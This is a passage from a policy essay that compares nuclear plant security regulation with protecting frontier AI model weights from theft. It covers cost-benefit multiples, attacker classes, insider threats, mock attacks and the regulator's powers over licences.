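If the system cost £60 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the owner would probably still have to install it, because a cost of three times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate when the possible accident is so large. At £300 million, fifteen times the benefit, the owner could probably refuse. The law sets no exact multiple, but in evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, British regulators suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

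The rule covers accidents, and Britain regulates nuclear security separately, but an AI developer could apply the same rule to theft of weights. In the break-even example, protection that cost $21 billion, including the delay to research, cut the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A director who thought a theft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would expect the protection to prevent $3 billion of losses a year, including ordinary losses. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, that director would vote against it. With a multiple of 10, the director could refuse only if it cost more than $30 billion, and so would have to vote for it, as would a colleague who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20.

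The rule still requires someone to estimate a probability and choose the multiple. A director who put the chance of catastrophe below about 1 in 1,800 could still refuse to pay. But the rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to pay if the evidence was too poor to show that the risk was small.

### What carries over to AI developers

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In each, an overseer stepped in because it believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. The systems worked less well if they lacked any of four things: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or rewards. The researchers then outlined and rated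 four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law and enforced by government | high, including against states | high | high |
| Approval needed to sell to the federal government | medium | medium | medium |
| Certification by an industry body | medium to low | medium to low | low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | low | low | low |

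The ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on the case studies and interviews. The nuclear system most resembles the first approach. AI developers have so far been closest to the last approach, since some have made voluntary security commitments, but Mitch and colleagues note that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is enough.

The practice of specifying an attacker is the easiest part of the nuclear approach to apply to AI, because RAND's five classes of attack already describe attackers by their people, time and money. A regulator could require every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model to be able to stop an OC4 operation, which has 100 people, a year and $10 million, without estimating what a catastrophe would cost. At present each developer both chooses the attacker it defends against and pays for the defences, which mixes the two roles much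 more closely than the NRC arrangement that GAO criticised. Even without a new law, a developer could let an outside body specify the attacker.

The NRC's treatment of insiders is also worth copying. Despite the industry's estimates of the cost, the NRC kept the violent insider in the threat that plants must be able to stop, and it gave plants credit for background checks, psychological evaluations and regular reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its most dangerous insiders from the threats its standard covers. A developer that kept them in would have to show how much its vetting and access controls reduced the risk.

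Mock attacks would need more adapting. A nuclear exercise lasts a few days, whereas a spy might spend a year inside a developer's network. Testers could save time by starting with a stolen password or a planted employee and seeing how far they got. They would also have to look for every copy of the weights, as the NRC's attackers look for every target set. Word of the test could leak, as it did before the nuclear exercise, and a security team that expects a test will watch its alarms unusually closely.

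NRC officials told GAO that stealing bomb material is harder than sabotage because thieves have to get out as well as in, while a suicidal saboteur only has to get in. Someone stealing model weights likewise has to get them out, which is why limits on outgoing data are so useful. But guards can't detect a copied file by taking inventory, as they can with missing containers of plutonium, because the original stays where it was.

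The nuclear division of duties between company and state fits AI developers less well. Anthropic's standard leaves out states that target it specifically, which resembles the nuclear exemption for enemies. But the NRC's test is what a private company can do, and a company can buy isolated networks, secure chips and guarded buildings whichever country the attacker works for. Under that test, the government would be responsible only for defences that a company cannot lawfully or practically provide, such as spying on a foreign intelligence service or retaliating against it.

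When the NRC excused nuclear plants from having to stop aircraft, it could also point to agencies that monitor the sky and had acted to protect the airspace over plants. Federal agencies warn AI developers about attacks, but none has taken over the defence of their networks in a comparable way. If a company is excused from defending against a threat, the public is protected only if someone else deals with it. If the government took on part of the work, it would have to decide how much of the cost to pay, a question raised in the proposals for public funding.

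### Where the likeness fails

Congress agreed on the danger of nuclear power before the industry existed. A 1954 Senate report on the law that opened the field to private companies warned of "grave threats to the very existence of civilization". Engineers also know what a meltdown is and which equipment prevents one. There is no such agreement about AI. Mitch and colleagues advise that strict government standards may make sense for policymakers who believe advanced AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones for those who do not. A regulator that names the attacker developers must be able to stop does not have to estimate the chance of catastrophe each time it sets a requirement, but legislators still have to judge that chance once, when they decide whether to have a regulator.

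Models also change much faster than reactors. After September 2001, the NRC took five months to issue its first emergency orders and 19 months to revise the design basis threat. Plants had until October 2004 to comply, and the NRC did not expect to finish the first round of exercises until 2007. If a model's lead halves every six to twelve months, between two thirds and nine tenths of it would be gone in 19 months. An AI regulator would need to rely on emergency orders much more than the NRC does, or write requirements for models that nobody has trained yet. The NRC also promised plants a period of stability after the revision. Making the same promise to AI developers would be risky because attackers get better tools every few months.

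The NRC's greatest advantage is its power over licences. A company cannot run a reactor until the NRC has approved its security plan, and the NRC can order changes at any time after that. No American body has comparable power over AI developers. California can fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but they do not need the state's permission to train a model or keep its weights. The strictest approach that Mitch and colleagues describe would require Congress to pass a law creating an institute in the Commerce Department, with powers to inspect developers, test their defences and suspend their operations.

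Without such a body, a developer could still copy much of the nuclear method by publishing the class of attacker it means to stop and paying outsiders to imitate such an attacker. But if the outsiders got through, the developer itself would decide whether to stop work until it had fixed the problem, and it would bear the cost of stopping.
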